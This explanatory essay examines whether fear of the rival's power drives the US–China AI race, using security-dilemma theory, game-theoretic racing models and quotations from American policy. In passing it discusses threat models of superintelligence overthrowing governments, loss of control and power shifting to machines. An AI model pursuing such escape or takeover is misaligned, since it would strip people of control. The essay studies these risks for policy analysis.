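# Is the US–China AI race driven by fear of the other side's power, and could trusted international institutions reduce it?

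## What does it mean to say that fear of the other side's power drives the AI race?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Companies in both countries build systems that write software, do research and carry out long tasks on their own, and both governments treat the technology as a source of economic and military strength. Officials, executives and journalists commonly call the competition a race. Some attribute it to profit, others to national prestige or the ordinary rivalry of great powers. Another explanation is that each side hurries mainly because it fears what the other would do with a commanding lead. If fear is the main cause, anything that credibly removed the danger should also weaken the race.

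Put as strongly and plainly as possible, the claim is a chain of four steps:

1. Advanced AI could give its first owner a lead so large that no rival could resist it or catch up.
2. The American government expects China to abuse such a lead, and the Chinese government expects the same of the United States.
3. Each therefore hurries, so as not to end up at the other's mercy.
4. A guarantee that neither could dominate the other would slow both, provided both believed it.

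Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out most of the reasoning that leads to racing. They adopt the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, without defending them, to show that a race would be ruinous even on those assumptions. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, explain the effect of a guarantee most clearly. They warn that coming second "could mean annihilation" if war broke out against an opponent with unassailable AI-powered forces. But if the leader always shared its best model with the laggard, nobody would gain a decisive military edge from having it, and "there is no AI race for global domination."

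The steps need different kinds of evidence. Engineers and military analysts can debate whether AI could confer such a lead. Speeches, documents and budgets give imperfect evidence of what each government expects of the other. The claim that a guarantee would slow the race is a prediction about a situation that has never existed.

### AGI, superintelligence and the decisive lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI.) The transition from AGI to superintelligence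 could be short, because AI systems that can do research could help design successors that are better at the same work, and the cycle could repeat, perhaps faster each time. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion.

All of this takes compute, the computing power that developers get from specialised chips and use to train and run AI. *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes access to these chips as the most important ingredient. Models improve as developers put more compute into them, and developers with more chips can also run more experiments to find better methods. A superintelligent model would be of limited use without the chips to run it. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less compute than its rival would run 10,000 times fewer copies of the model.

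A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival and prevent them from catching up. Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. First, the jump in capability would have to be very fast or sudden, because rivals who saw a gradual rise coming could build their own systems or attack the leader's project before it finished. Second, the AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still answer an attack with nuclear weapons can't be forced to submit.

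There are reasons to doubt that AI will meet either condition. Some analysts worry that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, thinks neither country is likely to gain a lasting lead, because Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. He adds that many developers of the atomic bomb expected the American monopoly on it to endure, but it lasted four years.

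Drexel also wrote, in June 2026, that even many optimistic researchers were growing sceptical of a sudden takeoff. Forecasts from later in the year do not fit that description very well. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if there is no slowdown. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two others estimated the chance of an intelligence explosion that would yield AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put it above 50 percent, and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind at around 20 percent. These are three people's judgments, and they concern what AI will be able to do rather than one country's power over another. Still, a government that thinks national survival is at stake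 would find even a 20 percent chance hard to ignore.

The fear explanation depends more on what officials believe than on whether they are right, because officials who think the winner will dominate have a reason to hurry either way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how this belief became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT, along with the expectation that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. Whether the belief is true still matters for the remedy, because if no lead could be decisive, better information might calm both governments about as well as a new institution would.

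### Fear and gain

Suppose a storm is coming and the only shop on the street has a limited stock of bottled water. Anna runs to the shop because she expects Ben to buy all of it and then charge her whatever he likes. Ben runs because he wants to resell the water to the whole street, and he would run even if Anna lived somewhere else. If the shopkeeper promises to set aside a few bottles for Anna and she trusts him, she can walk, but Ben will keep running because he still wants water to resell.

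A country driven by fear races to develop advanced AI so that it won't be at the mercy of a rival that gets it first. Another possible motive is gain, which means racing for the profit, prestige or dominance that winning brings, whatever the rival does. Both motives can produce the same visible behavior, which is one reason the causes of the AI race are hard to establish. A country may also mistake its rival's fear for a desire for gain. If both countries make this mistake, they may race even though each has only limited aims. International relations scholars call this problem a security dilemma.

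Katzke and Futerman base their argument on fear. They model states as putting survival first, and they note that advocates of an American race justify it as a way to keep adversaries from getting there first, not as a means to expansion or hegemony. Drexel, by contrast, describes "breakaway tech dominance" as the default, often unspoken, ambition of many leaders in Washington, who expect mastery of AI to raise American power over China generally and to affect economics, culture and politics around the world. The White House used similar language in its March 2026 legislative framework, which describes a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance" (quoted in Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

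An official could want dominance for the sake of safety, but whether the motive is safety or gain may hardly matter to Beijing. Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, infers that China's leaders must feel considerable insecurity and calls their fear rational. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. If he is right, one government's pursuit of gain causes the other's fear, so a guarantee would have to restrain whoever wants to dominate as well as reassure whoever is afraid.

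Even with a perfect guarantee, both countries would have good reasons to build AI. Goldstein and Salib expect its civilian uses in science, medicine and industry to matter more than its military ones, so they regard AI disarmament as a "nonstarter." A guarantee would remove the reason to get there first. How much the two countries would then slow down depends on how much of their present speed comes from fear of being second, which can't be determined from their speed alone.

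### Power over whom?

Concentration of power means control by a few actors. This could be one state dominating all others or one group holding power within a state, and either can frighten a rival.

The most obvious fear is of the other side's power over other states. Anthropic warns that AI will soon be able to alter the balance of power among nations, and wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It recommends tighter export controls on chips, which would hold back the Chinese developers it competes with, so both fear and commercial interest give it reason to support the policy. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority." Katzke and Futerman cite that phrase as an example of statements that give China and Russia clear reason to worry about their security.

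American fears of China also concern the Chinese government's power over its own people, though this is less obviously a foreign rival's business. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and arrests. Anthropic argues that powerful AI may remove this need and allow repression on a far larger scale, first in China and then, through exports, elsewhere. AI could also concentrate power in the United States. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled an American superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country too, making a successful coup far more likely. Beijing would have reason to dislike that prospect, because it could rely less on an American president's promise of restraint if the president might lose control of the system, or if a small group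 free of Congress and the courts decided how to use it.

For China's rulers the two kinds of power are hard to separate, because a foreign state with a decisive lead might use it to unseat them. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* warns Washington against giving the impression that American leadership in AI is an existential threat to the Communist Party's power at home. The article recommends reassuring Beijing instead, arguing that this could give Chinese leaders "more breathing room" to take precautions, which is the fourth step of the claim applied to China.

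Reducing one kind of concentration does not necessarily reduce the other. Even if two governments had exactly equal AI, a small group could still take control of each government.

### Who is racing?

"The United States" and "China" are both simplifications. In the United States, private firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do most of the racing. Ferguson counts two races, one between the superpowers and another between around five companies, or "perhaps just two." An American firm may hurry because it fears an American competitor, and an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself remove that fear, although Ferguson thinks a calmer relationship between the two countries would ease the rivalry between firms. The American government is not unified either. In May 2026, the White House postponed an executive order on reviewing advanced models at the last moment, after its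 former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed it. President Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a weaker version, which asks some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are companies too, but the party-state directs them much more closely. Drexel notes that official rules require frontier AI systems to "uphold core socialist values" and that Beijing invests tens of billions of dollars a year in technology that serves the state's priorities. Anthropic goes further and describes Chinese labs as under the party's jurisdiction and control. Labs directed this way can still face ordinary commercial pressure, and Anthropic itself mentions investors' worries about whether Chinese models can make money. "China is racing" could therefore mean that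 the party leadership wants superintelligence before the Americans have it, or that several companies are competing for customers. Evidence that companies are competing for customers does not establish that the leadership has that goal.

The word "race" has critics in both countries. Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that defining the relationship primarily as a race will reinforce division and mistrust. Anthropic objects that the word implies a finish line, after which one side has conclusively won, and expects an unending contest for advantage instead. This objection bears on the fear explanation because a decisive advantage would be such a finish line. If there is none, each side still has reasons to want to be ahead, but falling behind at one point would not settle the outcome, so the fear ought to be milder.

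As of late 2026 the Americans are ahead, by a margin that depends on the measure. According to the research group Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and up to about the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese developers may now be up to nine months behind. The gap in test scores is small. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models in Stanford University's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state press, put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures can all be right, since it may take many months to gain the last few points on a test. The gap in compute is far wider. The journalist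 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported Epoch AI's estimate that the United States acquired 78 percent of the world's new AI compute in the first half of 2026, and that China's share of computing power was about 10 percent.

Whether a seven-month lag is dangerous depends on how fast the leader is moving. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil described an intelligence explosion as something like ten years of progress in six months. At that pace, a seven-month lag would equal more than a decade of progress at the old rate, so today's narrow gap in test scores will do little to reassure a government that takes the possibility seriously.

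Two questions remain. Does fear of domination explain much of the hurry on each side? If so, could an institution that the US, China and other countries trusted make a guarantee against domination believable enough for the two governments to slow down?

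## How can fear produce a race that neither side wants?

The security dilemma can draw two governments into a race even if each only wants to be safe. In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. But Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

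Misunderstanding makes the problem worse. A government that believes its peaceful aims are obvious will take a rival's alarm as a sign that the rival has hostile plans. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told a Senate hearing that any nation that thought the new NATO treaty was directed against it should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when nobody is chasing them. By that reasoning, if the Soviet Union armed itself in response, it was only confirming that it had planned an attack. Governments can also underestimate a rival's hostility. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s had learned the lesson of 1914 too well, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy.

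### Attack, defence and AI

The dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defence, and when preparations for the two look alike. Jervis calls the situation "doubly dangerous" when both are true. Peaceful states then buy the same weapons as aggressors, and a state that waits to find out what its rival intends may find out too late. If defence is easier, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one of its own, and the competition tends to stabilise.

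Beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage matter as much as the facts. Before the First World War, most European leaders thought attack did, because Bismarck had won his wars quickly and with limited losses. So they lined up allies in advance, armed heavily and prepared to strike first. The war soon showed that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, their armies would have rushed to their own trenches rather than into enemy territory, and each could have done so without giving the others a reason to strike.

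No country can protect its cities from nuclear weapons, but a country that can still retaliate after a first strike is about as secure as if it could protect them. Missiles on submarines are especially reassuring because they are good for retaliation but poor at destroying other submarines, so each side can add to its own fleet without endangering the other's.

If AI could give one country a decisive advantage, it would come close to the worst case, because no defence would then hold. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt in *Against racing to AGI* that a small lead would be enough. If AI improves through many small steps, a country at the thirtieth step might dominate one at the fifteenth but not one just behind it. A country that falls behind could also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. The paper leaves the question open because an intelligence explosion might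 still quickly produce a large lead.

Defensive AI is also hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own systems or break into someone else's. Katzke and Futerman accept that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly indistinguishable, and conclude that arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence projects, because such a project would need enormous data centres that a rival could see, and because no economy yet depends on superintelligence. But a rival that saw the data centres would still not know what the project was for, because a government that wanted superintelligence only to protect itself would build the same data centres, buy the same chips and train much the same model as one that wanted to dominate the world.

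AI belongs in the most dangerous situation Jervis describes if a decisive advantage is possible. If theft and imitation erode leads, it belongs in a milder one, where two countries with modest aims could both feel fairly secure even though neither can tell the other's intentions from what it builds.

### Four outcomes and two games

Game theorists simplify the problem to two countries that can each race or hold back, which makes four outcomes. The letters below are Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's notation for how much one country values each outcome.

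| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | N: neither races | UN: only the rival races |
| The country races | UR: the country races alone | R: both race |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country most prefers to race alone (UR), followed by neither side racing (N), both racing (R), and only the rival racing (UN). It therefore does better by racing whether the rival holds back (UR over N) or races (R over UN). The rival reasons in the same way, so both race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

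The trust dilemma differs only in that N ranks above UR, so a country that is sure of its rival's restraint prefers to hold back too. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which a group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post. Each hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit. But a hunter who stays while another runs off after a rabbit gets nothing, so anyone who doubts the others has a reason to run first. The game has two stable outcomes, one in which everyone cooperates and one in which no one does, and fear alone can produce the bad one.

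Leaving out an option can easily make a trust dilemma look like a prisoner's dilemma. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would (N in the notation above).

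What an institution could do depends largely on whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country races even if it knows its rival will hold back, so better information about the rival doesn't help. In a trust dilemma, the same information might be enough to stop the race.

### How much trust is enough?

Let p be the probability, in the country's own estimate, that the rival will hold back. On average, holding back is then worth p × N + (1 − p) × UN, and racing is worth p × UR + (1 − p) × R. Holding back is the better choice when

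p × (N − UR) > (1 − p) × (R − UN).

The left side is what the country gains by matching the rival's restraint, weighted by the chance that the rival is in fact restrained. The right side is what it loses by holding back when the rival races, weighted by the chance of that. As long as N is above UR and R is above UN, solving for p gives

p > (R − UN) / ((R − UN) + (N − UR)).

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, N = 5, UR = 4, R = 2 and UN = 1. Then N − UR and R − UN both equal 1, so the country should hold back if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do the same.

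Now suppose an institution protects whoever held back, for instance by guaranteeing it access to the leader's best model, as Goldstein and Salib propose. Being the only one to hold back is still bad, but UN rises from 1 to 1.8. The threshold falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or 1/6, and the country can afford to hold back even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat. Suppose instead that there is no such protection, but that cheats face penalties that lower UR from 4 to 3. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 2), or 1/3. With both measures it is 1/11. (Protection does more than penalties here only because of the numbers: it removes four-fifths of the loss from being caught out, while the penalty merely doubles the cost of cheating.)

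Neither measure requires the two governments to like each other more. Jervis gives the example of a scheme proposed in Rhodesia in the 1970s, which would have guaranteed white residents a fair price for their property if they left. Such a guarantee could make a rush to leave less likely, even though it looks like an incentive to go. If many residents would stay as long as most others did, and feared above all being among the last to sell, the guarantee would make it safer for them to wait. Protection for a country that holds back in the AI race would work the same way, because the country would know it could survive a mistake about its rival.

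Verification affects p but not the payoffs. Katzke and Futerman point out that it doesn't have to be perfect, because the threshold in a trust dilemma is always below certainty. They add that the threshold falls as the gap between the payoffs of mutual restraint and mutual racing widens, but this is true only in some cases. If AI becomes more dangerous in a way that hurts a bystander as much as a racer, R and UN fall by the same amount and the threshold doesn't change. The danger makes restraint easier to the extent that it also lowers UR, the value of racing alone.

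A country's own behavior also influences p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races convinces its rival that racing is necessary, so the belief that a rival is bound to race can be self-fulfilling. They add that a country that holds back can still try to deter its rival or bargain with it.

### Why might racing alone be worse than mutual restraint?

The case for a trust dilemma depends on N being above UR, and advocates of racing would not concede this. Katzke and Futerman try to show that it follows from their own assumptions. If superintelligence could overpower every army, building it would invite a rival's attack, and its owner would have to control a system stronger than its own armed forces, which it had built in a hurry. Add the risk of a coup, and a state that wants above all to survive should prefer that nobody build it, though it would still rather race than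 be at a rival's mercy. Their illustrative payoffs are N = 10, UR = 2, R = 1 and UN = 0, which put the trust threshold at only 1/9. (In the usual order for such tables, their printed one gives the 2 to the side that holds back. That would make restraint the best choice in every case, so the argument needs it the other way round.)

An example in the same paper implies a much higher threshold. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and expects a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. Katzke and Futerman use the example to explain why a state concerned with survival might go ahead despite the danger to humanity. This is still a trust dilemma, since the United States would hold back if it were sure that China would too, but it would have to be more than 90 percent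 sure. Knowing that a situation is a trust dilemma therefore tells us little about how much trust the players need.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to advocates of racing and revise it in three steps.

| Stage of the argument | N | UR | R | UN | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who want to race | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
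| A mutual race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No amount is enough |
| The winner may not be able to dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Even certainty gives only a tie |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | More than 1/3 |

The first revision rests on a long list of dangers: loss of control, misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, social breakdown under rapid change, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Better technical safety research would directly address only the first. The others need laws, treaties and institutions, which take more time than a race would allow. But as the table shows, two countries can agree that a mutual race would be terrible and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes if they doubt the prize and believe in the benefits of cooperation, but the evidence for both is weaker than the evidence that racing is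 risky. The first revision may be too modest, though, because it leaves UR unchanged even though a country that raced alone would face some of the same dangers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that some dangers of a race, such as human extinction, may be much worse than a rival's domination. If so, a mutual race (R) could be worse for each side than holding back while the other races (UN). If each side also prefers mutual restraint (N) to racing alone (UR), holding back is best whatever the rival does, and neither side needs to trust the other. But if each side prefers UR to N, the result is the game of Chicken, in which each player most wants to race alone and least wants a mutual race. A player wins at Chicken by persuading the other that it won't back down, so a government in that position has reason to call the race inevitable whether or not it believes so.

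### When no amount of trust is enough

If UR is above N, the country prefers to race even when it's certain that the rival will hold back. If R is also above UN, the decision doesn't depend on p. The country would keep racing even if inspectors proved that the rival had stopped.

Greed is the obvious reason a government might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. If it wants prestige, markets or supremacy, it may value racing alone (UR) at 6 and mutual restraint (N) at 5. Penalties might still bring UR below N, but reassurance would achieve nothing.

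A government with no such ambitions can also prefer racing to mutual restraint if it wants safety that lasts. Restraint protects it only as long as both sides keep it up, while a decisive lead would protect it permanently. In the earlier example N was 5. Suppose restraint is worth that much only if it endures, and that there is a chance q that it will one day break down and leave the country at its rival's mercy, an outcome worth 1. Then N is 5 − 4q. Racing alone is worth 4, so the country prefers to race once q rises above 1/4, even if it completely trusts its rival for now.

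Jervis saw the same difficulty in ordinary politics, where even committed leaders can't bind their successors and a power that is satisfied today may be dissatisfied tomorrow. He thinks the dilemma is worst when states can be secure only by expanding, because peaceful states "must then act like aggressors." They might gladly give up expansion if someone could guarantee their safety, but without that guarantee, their preference doesn't change what they do.

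This sets a higher standard for institutions, because proof of what a rival is doing this year won't satisfy a government that worries about the next ten years. An institution would have to either make restraint last or ensure that even a lone winner of the race could not dominate. Lasting restraint is difficult because each side would have to make believable promises about power it doesn't have yet.

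### Racing by cutting corners

In the games so far, a country either races or doesn't, but real developers can also race a little harder by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works as planned with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

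A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity." A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe, successful AI as bad as a disaster. Enmity is close to a measure of fear, although a team could also have a high e because it wanted the prize for itself.

Armstrong and colleagues derive formulas for the level of precautions at which no team would gain by changing its own. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster when the maximum capability is 1. At that setting, full precautions set a team back so much that the best possible team taking them only ties with the worst possible team taking none.

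| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The direction of each effect is more informative than the numbers, which are not forecasts. The zero in particular depends on where the maximum was set. Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

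Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. When every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 40 percent. If the maximum capability is 2 instead of 1, two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of either's capability take full precautions. The risk rises to 33 percent if each knows its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both.

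Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied the same trade-off for states competing to introduce a dangerous military technology in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. In their model, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while close rivals who discover how close they are have reason to compete harder, so openness is most dangerous when the two sides are level. American and Chinese models score similarly on tests, but the two countries differ widely in compute, so it isn't obvious which effect would dominate.

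Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. In this model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

Governments need to know whether a rival is keeping an agreement, and in a trust dilemma that knowledge calms them. But if inspectors also reveal how good the rival's AI is, they may provoke a sprint. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy about capability can hinder the trust that an agreement needs. The ideal inspection would reveal only whether the other side has complied.

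### When self-interest favours a pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues ask when a self-interested state would stop developing superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose either to race or to pause and take full precautions. If a racing state wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. In a catastrophe both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. This is the main difference from the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which nothing was worse than a hated rival's victory.

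The result depends mostly on C. For two equally capable states with W = 1 and little uncertainty about who would win, racing is the only stable outcome in Roussel and colleagues' formulas when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma, where each pauses if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Reducing W, the winner's advantage, from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty while keeping W at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because extra speed no longer makes winning much more certain.

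When W = 1, a state at its rival's mercy gets 0, so C is how much worse a catastrophe would be than that. A government that considers domination by its rival as bad as human extinction has C = 0, and it races. Fear of the rival therefore counts against a pause, which becomes rational only when fear of the technology is a good deal stronger.

Unequal states can reach another outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion." The leader pauses because it is far enough ahead to do so safely, while the laggard races because it sees its only chance. An American official who fears that China would exploit a pause has something like this in mind. But the model produces this outcome only for certain combinations of gap and cost, and if the cost C is high enough, the laggard stops as well.

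After two states pause in this model, one of them still wins, though more safely, and the loser still gets 1 − W. The pause addresses the danger of uncontrolled AI but not the danger of domination. An institution that prevented domination would be represented by a lower W. The calculation above suggests that this would help, since a smaller prize makes a pause rational at a lower C.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly recognise the cost of losing control, citing open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley summit of 2023 and the creation of AI safety institutes. These indicate growing concern, but they don't show the value of C in Washington or Beijing, and most came before American policy turned towards dominance. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the calls for a pause and a prohibition that the paper mentions.

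### What the games leave out

The payoffs in all these models are assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that readers should attach little weight to their numbers beyond the order. The order is enough to identify which game the countries are playing, but it can't establish how much trust they need, because that depends on the sizes of the differences between payoffs, which nobody has measured.

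Models with different assumptions give different results. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the American research organisation RAND, includes the returns that countries earn along the way and their beliefs about costs and timing. Root (2026), also at RAND, adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, to a game of the race in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

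Most of the models also treat each country as one rational person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a president facing an election may act against the country's long-term interest, and that many smaller contests go on inside each country. The rivalry between AI companies is one of these.

Jervis notes that a prisoner's dilemma repeated indefinitely comes to resemble a stag hunt, because a player who cheats today can expect the other to retaliate tomorrow. He also recommends breaking one large exchange into many small ones, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Both ideas suit the present stage of AI, in which new models appear every few months and no single release is decisive. They would fail once one more step could give either side a decisive advantage, because the other side would have no later chance to retaliate. If that point exists, trust built through small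 exchanges might collapse just before it.

Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma will both race, and so will two countries in a trust dilemma if each doubts the other, so we can't tell from the race alone which game the US and China are in. We could tell only if one of them became confident that its rival would hold back, because it would then hold back too in a trust dilemma but keep racing in a prisoner's dilemma. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet had reason for that confidence.

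## Does fear of Chinese power drive American policy?

Americans who want their country to lead in AI give two kinds of reasons: fear of what China might do if it got ahead, and desire for what the United States could gain by staying ahead. Most of the important documents and speeches since 2021 contain both.

### From a commission's warning to a Manhattan Project

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and it published its final report in 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they feared that AI tools would be "weapons of first resort" in future conflicts, and argued that the United States could not defend itself against them without its own AI. They called China's domestic use of AI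 a "chilling precedent" for anyone who values liberty. They wrote that the United States "must win" the AI competition, and they wanted it to win the wider technology competition for prosperity as well as security.

In *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence came close to separating fear of China from the desire for gain. After listing Chinese advances in language processing, facial recognition and research, the commissioners wrote that none of these would worry them on security grounds if China were not ruled by a "single-party authoritarian regime" hostile to American interests. If they had cared only about gain, an equally strong democratic competitor would have been just as unwelcome. But they also expected the country with the most productive economy to be best placed "to seize the mantle of world leadership," which is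 a reason to want to beat any competitor, even a democratic one. The commission therefore had both motives. Despite its fear, it recommended a regular high-level dialogue with Beijing on technology and opposed cutting off all technology trade.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much starker argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, superintelligence would follow AGI within about a year and give its owner a decisive military advantage by speeding up every branch of science and technology. He argued that China was still in the race and might be able to establish a stable worldwide totalitarian regime if it won. He also warned that American safety work would hardly matter if another country stole the finished model, so he wanted much tighter security at the companies.

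This is nearly a pure form of the fear explanation. Yet in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the essay that deals with China, Aschenbrenner asks both whether the free world will survive and whether it can keep its "preeminence over the authoritarian powers," which is more than safety. The two goals are hard to tell apart on his premises, because if the first country to build superintelligence can dominate all the others, only that country is safe. Someone who believes this will call for American supremacy even if fear is their only motive. An official's talk of dominance is therefore weaker evidence of a desire for gain than it seems, at least if the official also believes that the winner takes everything.

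Aschenbrenner held no public office, but within months the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a similar idea to Congress. Its 2024 report recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Rendall et al.). That recommendation is consistent with fear of a Chinese AGI, but also with simply wanting an American one. The original Manhattan Project began largely because scientists feared a German atomic bomb, but it continued after Germany surrendered, so removing the fear that starts such a project may not stop it.

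### "Whoever wins AI wins"

Under President Trump, official language has shifted towards what the United States stands to gain from AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the White House described a race for "global dominance" in AI and argued that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. These gains were its main reason for wanting to win, though some proposals also reflected fear, including closer tracking of where advanced chips end up and government tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

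Trump has described the stakes in similar terms. In a July 2026 interview, he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" (IANS, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump about this the next day, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." According to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he also thought winning would help deal with the risks. At the United Nations later that month, he promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

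The slogan leaves out what the winner would do to the loser, so it could express either motive. Trump's answer in September is more informative because three of the industry's most prominent leaders had just said they wanted to go more slowly, and he cited China as a reason not to. Fear would explain his answer, but so would a wish to stay first. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, expressed fear more clearly. He accepted the need for "some guardrails" but said losing the American edge to China would threaten national security.

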